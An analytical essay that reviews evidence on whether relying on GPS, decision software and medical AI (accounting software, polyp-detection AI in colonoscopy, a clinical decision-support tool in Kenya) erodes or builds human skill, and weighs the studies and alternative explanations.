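Aporta did not test hunters without their receivers, so his evidence cannot show how much skill they had lost by using GPS. The experienced hunters he describes could still navigate well. Those who relied on GPS most were younger and had learned less to begin with, which suggests never-skilling more than atrophy. Several fatal and near-fatal accidents had alarmed the community, but inexperienced travellers also depended on snowmobiles, and a breakdown far from home could be fatal even if they knew their location.

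Aporta and Higgs explain the risk using the philosopher Albert Borgmann's argument that modern devices provide a result, such as a cup of coffee or a bearing, while hiding the work that used to produce it. People then lose the skill and companionship that came with the work. A hunter who steers by snowdrifts has to pay attention to the land, but one who uses GPS can ignore it. The *Popular Science* article *GPS gives directions, but what does it take away?* quotes the later version of their paper, which describes the GPS user's connection with the surroundings as "shallow".

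Critics of Borgmann object that people can also use devices in skilful and absorbing ways, as Airut did. Aporta and Higgs accept that most Igloolik hunters would reject the claim that GPS users are less engaged with the land. They also see GPS as a response to problems that other changes had caused. People who can hunt only at weekends have to travel in whatever weather they get, and those who cross the land at speed learn less about it. If so, giving up GPS would do little to restore the older skills unless hunters also had time to learn them. The local research centre tried to use young people's interest in GPS to teach navigation more broadly. Aporta reports that interest in the older methods grew, though nobody formally evaluated the course.

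### Taxi drivers with a demand forecast

A taxi driver's income depends partly on knowing where the next passenger is likely to be. Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *AI, Skill, and Productivity*, studied Japanese taxi drivers who used an AI that suggests routes where it predicts high demand. This tool is closer to the farmer's assistant than ordinary GPS is, because it advises drivers on where to look for passengers.

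Only the less skilled drivers gained from using the AI. They spent about 7% less time cruising for passengers, and the productivity gap between them and the highly skilled drivers narrowed by 14%. The AI apparently supplied some of what good drivers already knew about the city. But most of the gap remained, so good drivers either knew much more than the AI could predict or were better at using what they knew.

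These figures describe performance with the AI, so they are not evidence that the weaker drivers became more skilled. A new driver might learn from the suggestions which streets are busy at which hours, or might follow them for years and learn nothing about demand. Highly skilled drivers had little to gain from the AI, and following it anyway could harm their skill by giving them less practice at predicting demand themselves.

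### A ship that sailed on and tractors that stopped

The Air France pilots could not recover even though they knew at once that they had lost their speed readings. The officers of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not notice that anything was wrong, though recovery would have been easy. The US National Transportation Safety Board (1997) investigated the accident in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty*.

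The ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. Within about an hour, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading without correcting for wind or current. It gave a brief alarm and displayed the change in small letters, and the autopilot kept steering by these estimates. The ship gradually drifted off its route. On the evening of 10 June, it ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

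The officers had plotted the ship's position every hour, but always from the GPS receiver, much like the inattentive log-keepers Bainbridge had described. The bridge also had a working Loran-C receiver, which calculated positions from radio transmitters on land and would have revealed the error. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar roughly where he expected the one at the entrance to the shipping lane, and mistook it for that buoy. The second officer never saw the next buoy, but told the captain that the ship had passed it. When lookouts later reported blue and white water ahead, the second officer stayed on course.

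The investigators blamed the officers' over-reliance on the automated bridge, along with inadequate training and poor equipment design. This was automation bias, with little sign of atrophy, since comparing two receivers takes hardly any skill and the officers had more than 30 hours to do it. An AI assistant that mistakes one pest for another creates a similar problem, because it still gives a plausible answer.

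American farmers easily noticed when their satellite guidance failed in May 2024. The strongest solar storm in about 20 years reached Earth on 10 May, when many farmers in the Midwest were planting corn. Their tractors steer themselves by satellite, using corrections from a fixed station on the ground to keep each row within a few centimetres of its planned line. The storm disturbed the upper atmosphere, which the satellite signals pass through. Some tractors lost guidance, and others swerved off the line.

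404 Media (2024), in *Solar Storm Knocks Out Farmers' Tractor GPS Systems During Peak Planting Season*, reported that some farmers parked their tractors at the ends of the fields and waited. Neighbours could be of little help because many farms lost GPS at once. Not every farm was affected, but Terry Griffin, a specialist in precision agriculture at Kansas State University, estimated in NASA's *What NASA Is Learning from the Biggest Geomagnetic Storm in 20 Years* (2025) that the affected farms lost about $17,000 on average.

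That loss measures dependence but does not show that farmers had forgotten how to drive straight. Even a farmer who could still steer well by hand had a reason to wait, because later work would rely on the planned lines. A John Deere dealer in Kansas and Nebraska warned customers who had planted during the storm that their rows might not match the lines the guidance system would later follow. Those farmers could face the error again months later, when they sprayed or harvested with guidance that seemed to be working normally.

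## Accountants whose software was taken away

In 2015, a Finnish accounting firm switched off one of its programs for good, and its accountants found that they could no longer do the work without it. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described the case. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) added interviews, bringing the total to 25 with 16 people, and offered a theory of how the accountants had lost the skill.

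The firm, which the researchers call AccComp, has nearly 1,000 employees and keeps other companies' books. Rinta-Kahila explains in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (2024) that the firm's program followed fixed rules and involved no machine learning, so it was not AI. The accountants remember it as always right, so they had even less reason to check its work than users of an AI assistant that sometimes makes mistakes.

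In 2018, the researchers wrote that AccComp had used the program for over a decade, and Lenharo repeats this. In a later, more detailed paper, the researchers wrote that the firm installed it in 2008 and used it for seven years.

### What the program did

Fixed assets are things a company keeps for years, such as machinery, vehicles and buildings. Accountants spread the cost over those years as depreciation, but a Finnish company can use one rate in its own accounts and another for tax. The Finnish Tax Administration's *Depreciation expenses* gives the maximum tax deduction for machinery as 25% of its value each year.

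Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000 and plans to write off €10,000 a year for ten years. It can deduct up to €25,000 from its taxable income in the first year and 25% of the remaining €75,000, or €18,750, in the second. The accountant records the extra €15,000 and €8,750 as a "depreciation difference". In the fifth year, the maximum deduction falls below €10,000 and the difference starts to shrink. Mistakes carry over from year to year and become hard to trace. The law gives little practical guidance on filling in the forms, so accountants learn mainly by doing the work.

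Before 2008, AccComp's accountants did much of this by hand. They made frequent errors and routinely dealt with the tax office. With the new program, they entered the price of each asset and chose a depreciation method. The program calculated the depreciation, allocated the difference between the accounts and the tax return, and produced a report laid out like the official tax form. It also supplied answers to questions that tax officials were likely to ask. When the law changed, the supplier updated the program.

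### Why nobody noticed the loss

The program could show how it calculated a figure, but the accountants rarely looked. Sue, an experienced accountant (all the names are pseudonyms), recalled that "you didn't have to think about anything at all". Her colleague Amy often stopped listening during internal training, because the program would handle any change in the law. When the tax office queried a report, another accountant, Mary, copied the program's explanation into her reply. The accountants were still legally responsible for these reports.

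Managers had some idea that the firm needed to keep its expertise. They appointed one accountant as the "key user", who attended outside courses and taught the others. But these courses were optional for everyone else, and nobody tested what the accountants knew. The team leader, John, who had worked on fixed assets and managed the introduction of the program, told the researchers that nobody had recognised the risk at the time.

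The managers saw only good results. The accountants had more time for other work, and neither the tax office nor the auditors complained about the reports. But these results did not show what the accountants could do without the program. *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI...* (Athow, 2025) quotes Penttinen making a similar point, that the system was in a way "too perfect".

### The withdrawal

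In 2015, senior managers decided to move all accounting to one standard system. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. They had asked for certain features beforehand but could not give a full list because they did not know everything the old program did. Sue recalled that the people planning the change left out a "luxury feature", which turned out to be the function that allocated the depreciation difference. The key user disagreed with the decision to drop the program and left the firm soon afterwards.

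Some months later, the tax office and clients began asking why balance sheet figures did not match. Nobody had been allocating the depreciation differences. Amy said that the accountants "kind of didn't even know" that the program had done this or that someone needed to. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures. AccComp had to hire consultants from the program's supplier to trace the errors and correct the tax reports.

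Carol, who ran the department and knew fixed-asset accounting well, was surprised by how little the accountants understood. When she asked where certain numbers in a tax report came from, one of them answered that they came from the program's report. Lenharo says the accountants had forgotten several routine tasks, all in fixed-asset accounting. The researchers do not report any decline in the accountants' other work.

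### How they relearned the work

The accountants could still open old client records in an offline version of the program. They exported its forms to Excel and worked backwards to find out how it had calculated the figures, which let them solve some of the simpler cases. They also studied tax rules and the program's manual, asked colleagues in other departments for help and worked through difficult cases together. As they learned, they wrote instructions. The firm held workshops and sent the accountants on Chamber of Commerce courses, and this time attendance was compulsory.

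By mid-2017, about two years after the accountants lost the software, their skills were clearly improving. Mary said she no longer had to check the instructions all the time. Nobody measured how close the accountants had come to their earlier level, and the firm still bought help from the supplier for the hardest cases.

John saw some good in this "return to the roots", because people who understand the work are more likely to notice a wrong number. But he complained that manual work was reducing the firm's thin profit margins. Sue now spent most of her time on fixed assets, which had once been a small part of her job, and she disliked the change. AccComp later tried to automate some of the more repetitive steps in the new system.

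The accountants had a lot of help with relearning. The old records were still readable, the supplier was still in business, and Carol and Sue had both done the work by hand. A firm without any of these would probably have needed much longer.

### Is it a vicious circle?

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues base their explanation on a pattern that the management writer Peter Senge calls "shifting the burden". A tired person can sleep more or drink coffee. Coffee works sooner, but someone who relies on it may never deal with the lack of sleep and may come to need more coffee. Similarly, accountants can get better at a burdensome task, which takes time, or hand it to a program, which helps at once.

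In the researchers' model, reliance on the program leads to complacency, which they define as the assumption that all is well. Complacent accountants pay less attention to the task, so their skills fade. The task then becomes harder, so they have more reason to rely on the program. In a second vicious circle, managers see the time saved, stop worrying about skills and do little to enforce training, so the accountants pay even less attention.

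The interviews support some of these links much better than others:

| Proposed link | Evidence from the interviews | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance leads to complacency | Sue, Amy and John recalled trusting the program because it worked so well | Good |
| Complacency reduces attention | Accountants ignored explanations, stopped listening in training and copied answers | Good |
| Less attention weakens skill | Accountants struggled after 2015, but they had also stopped practising | Partial |
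| Weaker skill deepens reliance | Interviewees found reports hard to check without understanding the process, but did not describe relying more as their skills faded | Weak |
| Good results make managers lax about training | Managers saw no need to enforce it, but it is unclear whether they had ever been stricter | Partial |

The last step in the circle has the weakest support. The accountants checked the program's work less and less, but they said this was because it made no mistakes. They may simply have stopped practising because the program worked, and then forgotten how to do the task. In that case, the loss should level off once people have forgotten whatever they no longer practise. But if there is a circle, people who start by handing over a small part of their work could end up handing over nearly all of it. AccComp's accountants handed over most of the task at the start, so their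 experience is a poor test of this.

Attention and practice are also hard to separate. The key user relied on the same program but kept studying the rules, and the researchers describe this person's departure as a critical loss of knowledge. This suggests that someone can keep at least some expertise by paying attention while a program does the work. But the researchers did not interview the key user, who may have known more than the others from the beginning.

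The researchers later showed their model to four practitioners at two other accounting companies, who recognised the problem from their own work. Their reaction makes it more likely that complacency is common in accounting, but it is not evidence that losing skill makes accountants rely more on software.

### Other explanations

Only four of the employees interviewed had experienced the loss of skill first-hand. Nobody tested the employees' skills before the firm installed the program or when it switched the program off, and there was no similar firm for comparison. The researchers interviewed them between 2016 and 2020 about events going back to 2008. People who have just been through an embarrassing failure may remember themselves as more careless, or more skilled beforehand, than they were. The researchers did interview some employees several times and ask them about inconsistencies.

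Some of the apparent loss was never-skilling, meaning that the skill was never learned. Amy and Mary had joined the department around the time the program arrived, and Amy had never done this kind of accounting without it. The evidence for atrophy therefore comes mainly from Sue and John, who had learned the work earlier.

Mistakes after 2015 are weak evidence of lost skill on their own, since mistakes had also been common before 2008. Stronger evidence is that the accountants left a whole step undone for months and none of them noticed. Some of their difficulties may have had little to do with forgetting, because the tax rules change often and the accountants had stopped keeping up with the changes. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues count this as skill erosion too, but an accountant who has only missed a few rule changes should need less retraining than one who has forgotten the method.

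The case also came to light by chance, when an accountant mentioned it during general interviews about automation. Penttinen told Athow that companies are usually reluctant to discuss such failures. Other firms may have hidden similar problems, or dropped their software without trouble and had nothing to report. One case cannot show how common either outcome is.

### Was it a mistake to let the skill go?

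The program made AccComp's work faster and more accurate for seven years. According to Rinta-Kahila, the accounting manager still considers it highly beneficial and thinks that complacency caught his team off guard. The program never failed, and keeping every accountant in full practice in case it did would have used up much of the time it saved.

Economic models support this reasoning up to a point. Gan and Gan's simulated organisation knowingly accepted such a loss. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) adds that a firm may not get the full return on keeping workers in practice, because they can take their skills to another employer. AccComp had put most of its training into one person, who then left. But the interviews do not suggest that anyone there had weighed the savings against the risk. Letting most of the accountants lose the skill may have been sensible while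 the program was in place, but it made removing the program much riskier, and the managers who decided to remove it did not know that.

The program still worked, and the firm chose when to stop using it. If the managers had first asked the accountants to prepare a few clients' reports by hand, they would probably have discovered the problem in time to retrain people or run both systems together for a year. *AI Debris* (2026) cites the case to argue that organisations often expect human abilities to return when they remove a system. A farmer who loses an AI assistant because of an outage or a shutdown by its provider may get no chance to prepare.

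The loss was also more damaging in this type of work because a missing depreciation entry causes no immediate trouble, and errors could build up across many clients before anyone had to deal with them. The accountants learned what was missing only because the tax office and the clients were also checking the figures.

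## Endoscopists with an AI that spots polyps

Nobody tested AccComp's accountants before they got their program or when they lost it, but clinics routinely record how often doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies, which are examinations of the large intestine. Researchers can use these records to check whether doctors who have got used to AI do worse without it. Groups in Poland, Japan and Norway have done so, and only the Polish group found a decline.

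An endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera along the intestine, then slowly withdraws it while inspecting the lining on a monitor. The doctor is looking for growths called polyps, especially adenomas, a type that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers, but the rate also depends on an unknown number, how many of their patients have adenomas.

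The AI analyses the live picture and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor then decides whether it is one and whether to remove it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Clinical Gaze* (Heinlein, 2026) describes examinations in Germany in which green boxes flashed, vanished or held steady on the screen. One specialist told Heinlein that the AI was like having ten extra eyes, but switched it off a few minutes later because the boxes annoyed her. The AI can mark only what the camera shows, so the doctor still has to steer the endoscope, flush away fluid and smooth out the folds of the lining.

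### A decline at four Polish centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI as part of a trial that switched it on some days and off others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with examinations done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

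| Examinations with at least one adenoma | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| All centres, AI off | 226 of 795 (28.4%) | 145 of 648 (22.4%) |
| Centre 1, AI off | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) |
| Centre 2, AI off | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) |
| Centre 3, AI off | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) |
| Centre 4, AI off | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) |
| All centres, AI on | – | 186 of 734 (25.3%) |

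The overall adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69). Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that a drop at several centres and among most of the doctors pointed to "a genuine change in behavior".

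### Did the doctors change, or the patients?

The last row of the table is hard to explain by deskilling alone. In an earlier trial, the same device increased detection by about 20% in relative terms. If the patients and the doctors' skills had stayed the same, the doctors should have found adenomas in about 34% of examinations with AI. They found them in 25.3%, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months before.

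Deskilling could account for this only if it also affected the days when the AI was on. If the doctors had only stopped searching the picture, the AI's boxes would have made up for it, and the AI should have raised detection by an unusually large amount. It raised detection by three percentage points, or about 13% in relative terms. If the doctors had become less careful about exposing the lining, they would have found less on both kinds of day, because the AI cannot mark a polyp that never appears on the screen. But a change in the patients or in working conditions would also have lowered both rates, even if no one had lost any skill.

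Chance may also have played a part. Examinations with AI had an adjusted odds ratio of 0.80 compared with those before the AI was introduced, with a confidence interval from 0.63 to 1.02. The true rate with AI may have been as good as the earlier one, or much worse.

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Patients who could wait may have been less likely to have adenomas, but the records are too incomplete to tell. The reason for the examination is missing in 35% of cases before the AI was introduced and 40% after.

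Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, who have more adenomas. The researchers adjusted for sex and age, but divided age only into under and over 60. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the groups probably remain. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible cause.

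The study also lacks withdrawal times, which show how long the doctors spent inspecting the lining on the way out. Doctors see less when they hurry, and if these doctors had started to hurry, the cause might have been overconfidence from using the AI or the new mix of appointments leaving them less time. Zhou also notes that their detection rate was low throughout, at 25.7% for all the examinations without AI, compared with a US target of 35%.

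The detection rate fell more among the five female endoscopists (from 37.5% to 22.4%) than among the 14 men (from 25.2% to 22.4%). The women carried out about a quarter of the later examinations without AI but accounted for about two-thirds of the shortfall in detections. In UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique concludes that the best performers are at the greatest risk.

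Budzyń and colleagues suggest regression to the mean as another explanation. A centre with an unusually high rate over three months has probably had some luck, which is unlikely to last. This could explain why the highest rates fell most, but not why the average fell and no centre improved.

### Lost skill or lapsed attention

Lack of practice is an unlikely cause of the decline, since three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. The data include only about 39 AI-assisted examinations per doctor, plus however many each did in the settling-in period. The doctors also kept working without AI, and the number of unassisted examinations in the study fell by only about a fifth. In the retention research, even people who stopped using a physical skill altogether took over six months to lose half of their gains in accuracy.

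Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without it. That would be a lapse of attention, like that of the farmer who no longer walks her rows, and doctors might recover from it quickly. Working without AI, the doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as they had before AI was introduced, and eight cancers compared with six, which suggests that any lapse mainly affected less serious growths. But advanced growths are rare, and the study could easily have missed a decline in finding them.

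Eye-tracking gives some idea of how using AI might change attention. In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time* (Troya, Fitting and colleagues, 2022), 21 participants with varying experience watched 29 colonoscopy videos both with and without an AI. The AI spotted polyps sooner than the participants did but did not speed up their reactions. When it was on, their eyes travelled a shorter distance and they mistook normal tissue for polyps more often.

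Where endoscopists look affects what they find. *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy*, a review, links looking at the edges of the picture with finding more polyps. *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, a report by the American Gastroenterological Association, describes a randomised trial of a system that guided endoscopists' gaze towards the edges of the screen. The guided group found adenomas in 53.3% of patients, compared with 39.2% in the control group, although both groups spent about the same time looking. German doctors described to Heinlein a similar habit of scanning in circles. One complained that young colleagues using AI "just stare into the centre" and wait for a box.

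But Troya and colleagues recorded what people did only while the AI was on, so their experiment does not show whether doctors still look at less of the screen when working without it. They would have to for this to explain the Polish result.

Doctors who wrote to the journal disagreed about what the decline meant. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, argue that doctors with boxes to rely on may have put less effort into searching each image and more into exposing the whole lining. But if the Polish doctors had done this successfully, they should have found more with the AI than before it arrived.

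Levartovsky and Kopylov pointed out that the study had not counted sessile serrated lesions, precancerous growths that look different from ordinary adenomas. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that deskilling might be greater for these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort. They also said their study was meant to generate hypotheses, a more cautious position than the one Budzyń and Romańczyk took in the interview.

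### Three years at a Japanese centre

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed colonoscopies at one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the two kinds of room, so doctors worked both with and without the AI. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it.

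They tracked the doctors by cumulative-sum analysis, which keeps a running score of results against an expected rate. In a simple version with an expected rate of 25%, each examination that finds an adenoma adds 0.75 to the score, and each one that does not subtracts 0.25. After 100 examinations, the score is unchanged if the doctor found adenomas in 25% of them, five points lower if she found them in 20%, and five points higher if she found them in 30%. A graph of the score starts to bend soon after performance changes, whereas a yearly average might hide the change.

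Okumura and colleagues divided doctors into high detectors, whose detection rate was at least 25% before the AI was introduced, and low detectors, whose rate was below that. In examinations without AI, neither group declined. The high detectors' learning curves rose more steeply, while the low detectors' curves did not change significantly.

Three years is a much better test of gradual loss than three months. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never had AI, so nobody knows whether these doctors would have improved more without it. Matching made the 2021 and 2023 patients similar, but the two groups may still have differed. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an otherwise favourable editorial, points out that the study covered only one centre, included no beginners, and had developers of the AI on its research team.

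Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, also noticed in the data that doctors had found more invasive cancers and more high-grade adenomas, the most abnormal kind, when they worked without AI. Henry and East suggest that the AI may distract doctors from serious growths by drawing their attention to trivial ones.

*Reply to Henry and East* (Okumura et al., 2026) confirms that invasive cancers made up 1.8% without AI (31 cancers) and 0.7% with it (16), while high-grade adenomas made up 4.6% (79 adenomas) and 3.0% (72). In groups of equal size, counts of 79 and 72 give similar percentages, so the reported percentages may be shares of all the growths found rather than of patients.

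The difference in cancers is harder to dismiss, but distraction by the AI probably doesn't explain it. The cancers averaged about two centimetres across, and a doctor is unlikely to overlook one that large because of a box elsewhere on the screen. Okumura and colleagues think it more likely that the patients differed in ways the matching missed. If so, those differences could also have affected the adenoma results.

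### A Norwegian trial that took the AI away

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test so far. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori had also worked on the Polish study, but this time the measure was how often doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

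| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Six of the 13 doctors had lower rates in the last phase than in the first, five had higher rates, and two had about the same.

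The experienced doctors are the closest match for those in Poland. Their odds ratio after the AI was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23% or a rise to about 31%, so a modest loss is possible. A decline as steep as the Polish one (odds ratio 0.69) looks unlikely for this group.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary. Doctors there were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A temporary decline would fit a lapse of attention better than atrophy. But the experienced Norwegian doctors had found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The trial also did not count polyps under 5 mm, where most of any loss may have occurred. Among the less experienced doctors, about 17 months of extra practice between the first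 and last phases could have offset a loss.

*AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at Veterans Health Administration facilities in the United States, a much larger sample than the Polish study's. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 facilities that received AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 that did not. In the Polish study, Budzyń and colleagues had suggested that AI does well in randomised trials partly because it has deskilled the doctors in the control groups. That cannot explain this gain, because the control facilities had no AI devices. But these figures were recorded with AI available, so they don't show what the doctors could do without it.

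The danger for trainees is never-skilling, or failing to acquire the skill in the first place. An editorial that Calafiore cites warns that trainees could come to depend on AI, which would hide their lack of skill until the AI was removed. Trainees might also learn from the AI, as some primary-care staff seem to have done with theirs. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later work of six endoscopists and found better results among those who had trained with AI, but with so few people, ordinary differences in ability could explain this. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (2026) pooled five trials and found that AI improved detection while it was on. It identifies trainees' later performance without AI as the priority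 for research.

### When the AI is wrong

The AI can mark healthy tissue or miss a polyp. In an experiment by Troya and colleagues, participants misread healthy tissue more often with the AI on. This may be automation bias, though not all of the participants were specialists.

Experienced doctors seem fairly ready to overrule a false mark. In one examination that Heinlein describes, the AI kept marking an area that a resident and a nurse could not identify. They injected saline under it to see its outline but were still unsure. A specialist then looked at the screen and said it was not a polyp. A head of department told Heinlein about the opposite mistake, in which the AI classed a polyp as harmless. The doctor removed it anyway, and laboratory tests confirmed that this was right. People may remember such successes better than the times they were wrong to overrule the AI.

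Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists for *When AI Meets Expertise* (2026). Early-career doctors often responded to every alert, while most late-career doctors had stopped using the AI because they distrusted it and found it distracting. Some studies have counted 26 or 27 false alarms per colonoscopy, most of them brief, so doctors have good reason to check the AI's alerts. The interviews suggest that the most experienced specialists are more likely to ignore the AI than to follow its advice, but the study did not test how often early-career or late-career doctors were right.

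A polyp the AI misses is more dangerous than a false alarm, because the doctor has no box to check. She will find the polyp only if she is still searching the image herself. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment on mammograms in which doctors became significantly worse at detecting cancer when they expected help from AI. A specialist who is good at rejecting false alarms could still miss a polyp because she expects the AI to mark it.

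## Clinic staff and call-centre workers who seem to have learned from an AI

At Penda Health, a network of primary-care clinics in Nairobi, an AI comments only after the clinician has written something down, whereas the AI that spots polyps works while the doctor is still searching. The Penda clinician still has to make her own decision, and her first draft shows how well she made it. Those first drafts improved over 11 weeks. In another study, customer-support workers who had used an AI for a few months worked faster than they had before using it, even when the AI was down.

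### An AI that checks the clinician's notes

Penda relies on clinical officers, who study for three years and then spend a year in a supervised internship. They treat patients of all ages for almost anything, often with no senior colleague to ask.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe Penda's tool, AI Consult, in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Each time a clinician finishes an important part of the patient's electronic record, such as the history, diagnosis or medicines, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The response takes less than three seconds on average. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that she can open or ignore. A red alert, for a likely serious error, is a pop-up that she has to acknowledge before she continues. She can then change her decision or keep it.

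In an earlier version, clinicians had to press a button to ask for feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda therefore made the checks automatic, but limited pop-ups to serious problems so that clinicians would not start ignoring them.

Michigan Public (2026) describes a visit in which a clinical officer named Njeri listened to an infant's chest and heard a whoosh, a possible sign of a heart defect. She credited the AI and said she would have missed it "on any other day". A specialist confirmed the defect. The AI helped this child, but Njeri has learned from it only if she would now check a similar infant's heart without being prompted.

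### Fewer errors and fewer warnings

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 57 clinicians who had it with 49 who did not, over nearly 40,000 visits. The software also ran invisibly for the second group, so the researchers could see which alerts it would have raised.

A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the AI, rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the main part of the study, from March, clinicians with the AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. About a week later, 3.8% of patients who saw a clinician with the AI said they felt no better, compared with 4.3% of the others, which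 was not a significant difference.

Those results describe clinicians working with the AI. The evidence of learning comes from how often its first response to some part of the record was red:

| Visits with a red response | With AI, at the start | With AI, at the end | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First response to any part of the record | 45% | 35% | 45–50% |
| Last response to any part of the record | 35–40% | 20% | 35–40% |

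The fall in red last responses shows that clinicians were acting on more of the alerts. The fall in red first responses is more interesting, because clinicians had not yet had any feedback on that part of the record. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes. If they had become complacent, as AccComp's accountants did, and written careless drafts for the AI to correct, first responses would have been red more often.

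### Better medicine or better notes?

A clinician can avoid a red alert by making a better decision, or by describing the same decision more fully. For example, Penda had instructed the AI to raise a red alert whenever vital signs were missing, so a clinician who starts recording them will get fewer alerts even if her diagnoses are no better.

Longer notes alone do not explain the fall in alerts. The median note grew from about 500 to 600 characters among clinicians with the AI, but it grew almost as much among clinicians without it, from 400 to 490, and their alerts did not fall. The content that clinicians with the AI added may still have contributed to the fall.

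The AI's first responses to treatments improved too, with the share of visits that drew a red one falling by 10 to 15 percentage points. A red response to a treatment is harder to avoid just by writing more. But by the time a clinician enters a treatment, the AI has already commented on the history and the diagnosis, so a better first treatment may reflect help received a few minutes earlier. Korom and colleagues reply that first responses to the history, which come near the start of the visit, improved as well. However, the history is also where fuller notes are most likely to improve the AI's response. Dismissing the learning altogether would therefore require two explanations, fuller notes for the histories and earlier help for the treatments.

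The physicians' ratings give some reason to think that the alerts reflected the quality of care. The physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits where the last response to the diagnosis was red and 21% where it was green. But they rated the finished records. If they had rated the first drafts, they could have judged directly whether the clinicians' own decisions had improved.

Even if the clinicians did learn, they may not have learned from the alerts. In the first month, clinicians with the AI left almost as many problems uncorrected as those without it. From March, Penda added weekly coaching from respected colleagues and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. Its engineers had also just made the alerts faster and more reliable. The comparison group makes it unlikely that a change in the patients or the season caused the improvement. But only clinicians with the AI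 received the coaching, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the coaching from that of the alerts.

OpenAI paid for the study, helped to analyse it and employed several of its authors. An independent group could settle much of the doubt by switching the tool off for a few weeks and having physicians rate the results. Penda may be reluctant to switch it off. "We probably wouldn't want our clinicians to be completely without this," Korom told Time.

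### A second trial at the same clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a version of AI Consult with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients at Penda's 16 clinics. The Gates Foundation paid for this trial, and clinicians received no extra incentives to use the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.55 to 1.08) includes 1, which would mean no difference.

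Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 of the visits and more often judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the AI. They also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% mostly or definitely sound. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. They were evidently not following the AI blindly, but the reviewers thought that most of their decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.

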